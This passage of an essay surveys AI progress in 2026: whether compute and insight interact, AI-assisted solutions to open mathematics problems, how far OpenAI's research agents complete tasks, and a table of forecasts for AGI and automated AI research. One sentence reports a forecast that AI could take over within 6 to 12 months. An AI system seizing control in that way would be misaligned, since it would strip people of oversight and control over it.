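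A new insight could cause a larger jump the later it arrives. Ngo argues that if computing power and insight multiply each other's effects, an insight has more impact when people have more computing power. The transformer seems to have worked this way, since its advantage over older designs grew with scale. If computing power and insight can instead substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power would keep progress steady even when ideas arrive irregularly, and forecasters could extrapolate progress without predicting individual ideas.

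Smooth progress can still be very fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### When AI does the searching

AI can try far more ideas than people can, but the attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which ones worked. Mathematics shows how much AI can do when answers are easy to check. By early December 2026, according to djbinder, people and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. The average over that earlier period was therefore less than one a year, close to the 1% per problem per year that Hisano and Sornette had estimated from older conjectures, and the new pace was more than 60 times as fast. The previous record was four in a year. The most famous result was a proof of the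 Riemann hypothesis on 20 November by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models.

OpenAI released an even larger batch on 6 October, with 372 results from about 4,000 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). By OpenAI's count, 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about as much, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 in total for each result. That is very cheap for research mathematics, even though the model failed on about nine problems out of ten.

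If each attempt has the same chance of success, doubling the number of attempts people can test in a year halves the average wait. AI can write thousands of proofs, and a computer can check many of them. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Checking the others takes more work. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and found that 14 more needed repairs.

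Counterexamples are often the easiest results to check. AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). But counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results, so AI has done well at general proofs too.

The pace may not last. The easier problems are likely to be solved first, so the roughly 3,600 that OpenAI's model failed to solve are probably harder on average than the ones it solved, though better models could make up for that. A forecaster who relied on the old 1% rate in early 2026 would still have been badly wrong, even though that rate had been fairly steady for decades.

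The proofs are also evidence against Benson-Tilsen's claim that AI is poor at truly new problems, at least in mathematics. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, a collection of mathematicians' comments that Proofs and Prompts published in October 2026, Roman Sauer says he recognised a trick from his own work in two of OpenAI's solutions. He was stunned because the two problems had so little in common, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". Benson-Tilsen could reply that applying a known trick is different from inventing one. But Sauer remarks that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly. If Arthur is right that inventions combine older technologies, the next breakthrough in AI may not require a wholly original idea either.

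### Where testing is slow

AI research is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than most science. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for the code that runs finished models for users.

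These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. People presumably keep much of the work that they expect agents to get wrong. The low score for code is also slight evidence against the idea that AI does well wherever people can check the results. Engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs, yet the agents still usually failed. Easy checking makes it possible to learn from many attempts, but some tasks are hard even when their results can be checked.

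OpenAI said in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity, because research has other bottlenecks.

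Testing is one limit on how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a team needs two weeks to plan and program an experiment and another two weeks to run it. If AI eliminates the planning and programming time, each experiment still takes two weeks, so a series in which each experiment depends on the last goes only twice as fast. The team can run independent experiments at the same time, but only until it runs out of processors.

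The limit is tighter in antibiotics. An AI model can propose millions of molecules in the time it takes to test one on animals, and a human trial takes years, so proposing more molecules hardly changes the number of drugs that people can test. AI can still shorten the wait by raising *p*, but so far it has done so mainly at the first step, finding compounds that kill bacteria in a dish.

Machine learning lies between mathematics and medicine in how quickly researchers can test ideas. A computer can score a small model within hours, but the advantage of a new paradigm such as the transformer may appear only at a large scale, where each attempt is expensive. An AI that proposes a thousand designs a day still has to wait for processors or guess which designs to test at that scale.

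### The latest forecasts

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will reach milestones close to AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median of 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

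The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than this AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

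Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
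| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Some of the gap comes from the choice of milestone. To count as AGI in the survey, a system has to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that can do AI research could come first and help to build such a system. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how quickly that would happen. Kokotajlo thinks AI that improves AI software will probably set off very rapid progress within a few years, even without more computing power. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

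The timing of the forecasts matters too, because the experts answered months before the wave of mathematical results and before METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

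Forecasters have recently mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the April and May survey, the median forecasts were that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks between three and four hours long with 80% reliability. METR measured a model at just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

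Forecasts have moved in both directions, so a run of underestimates is not a reason to accept the earliest date. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the spring, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Such large changes suggest that much of the uncertainty is about the rate of progress, and better measurements could reduce that uncertainty.

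The forecasts would also spread out if growth slowed. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so the same extra difficulty would add more time to a late forecast than to an early one. A deliberate pause would have a similar effect, and nobody can calculate its likelihood from past discoveries.

None of these forecasts gives a date for a new paradigm. In most of them, AI could reach the milestone through many improvements to existing methods, so an early date does not imply an early breakthrough. Alexander's calculation does estimate when a breakthrough will come, but for an advance as large as the transformer, the middle 80% of its dates runs from 2027 to 2107.
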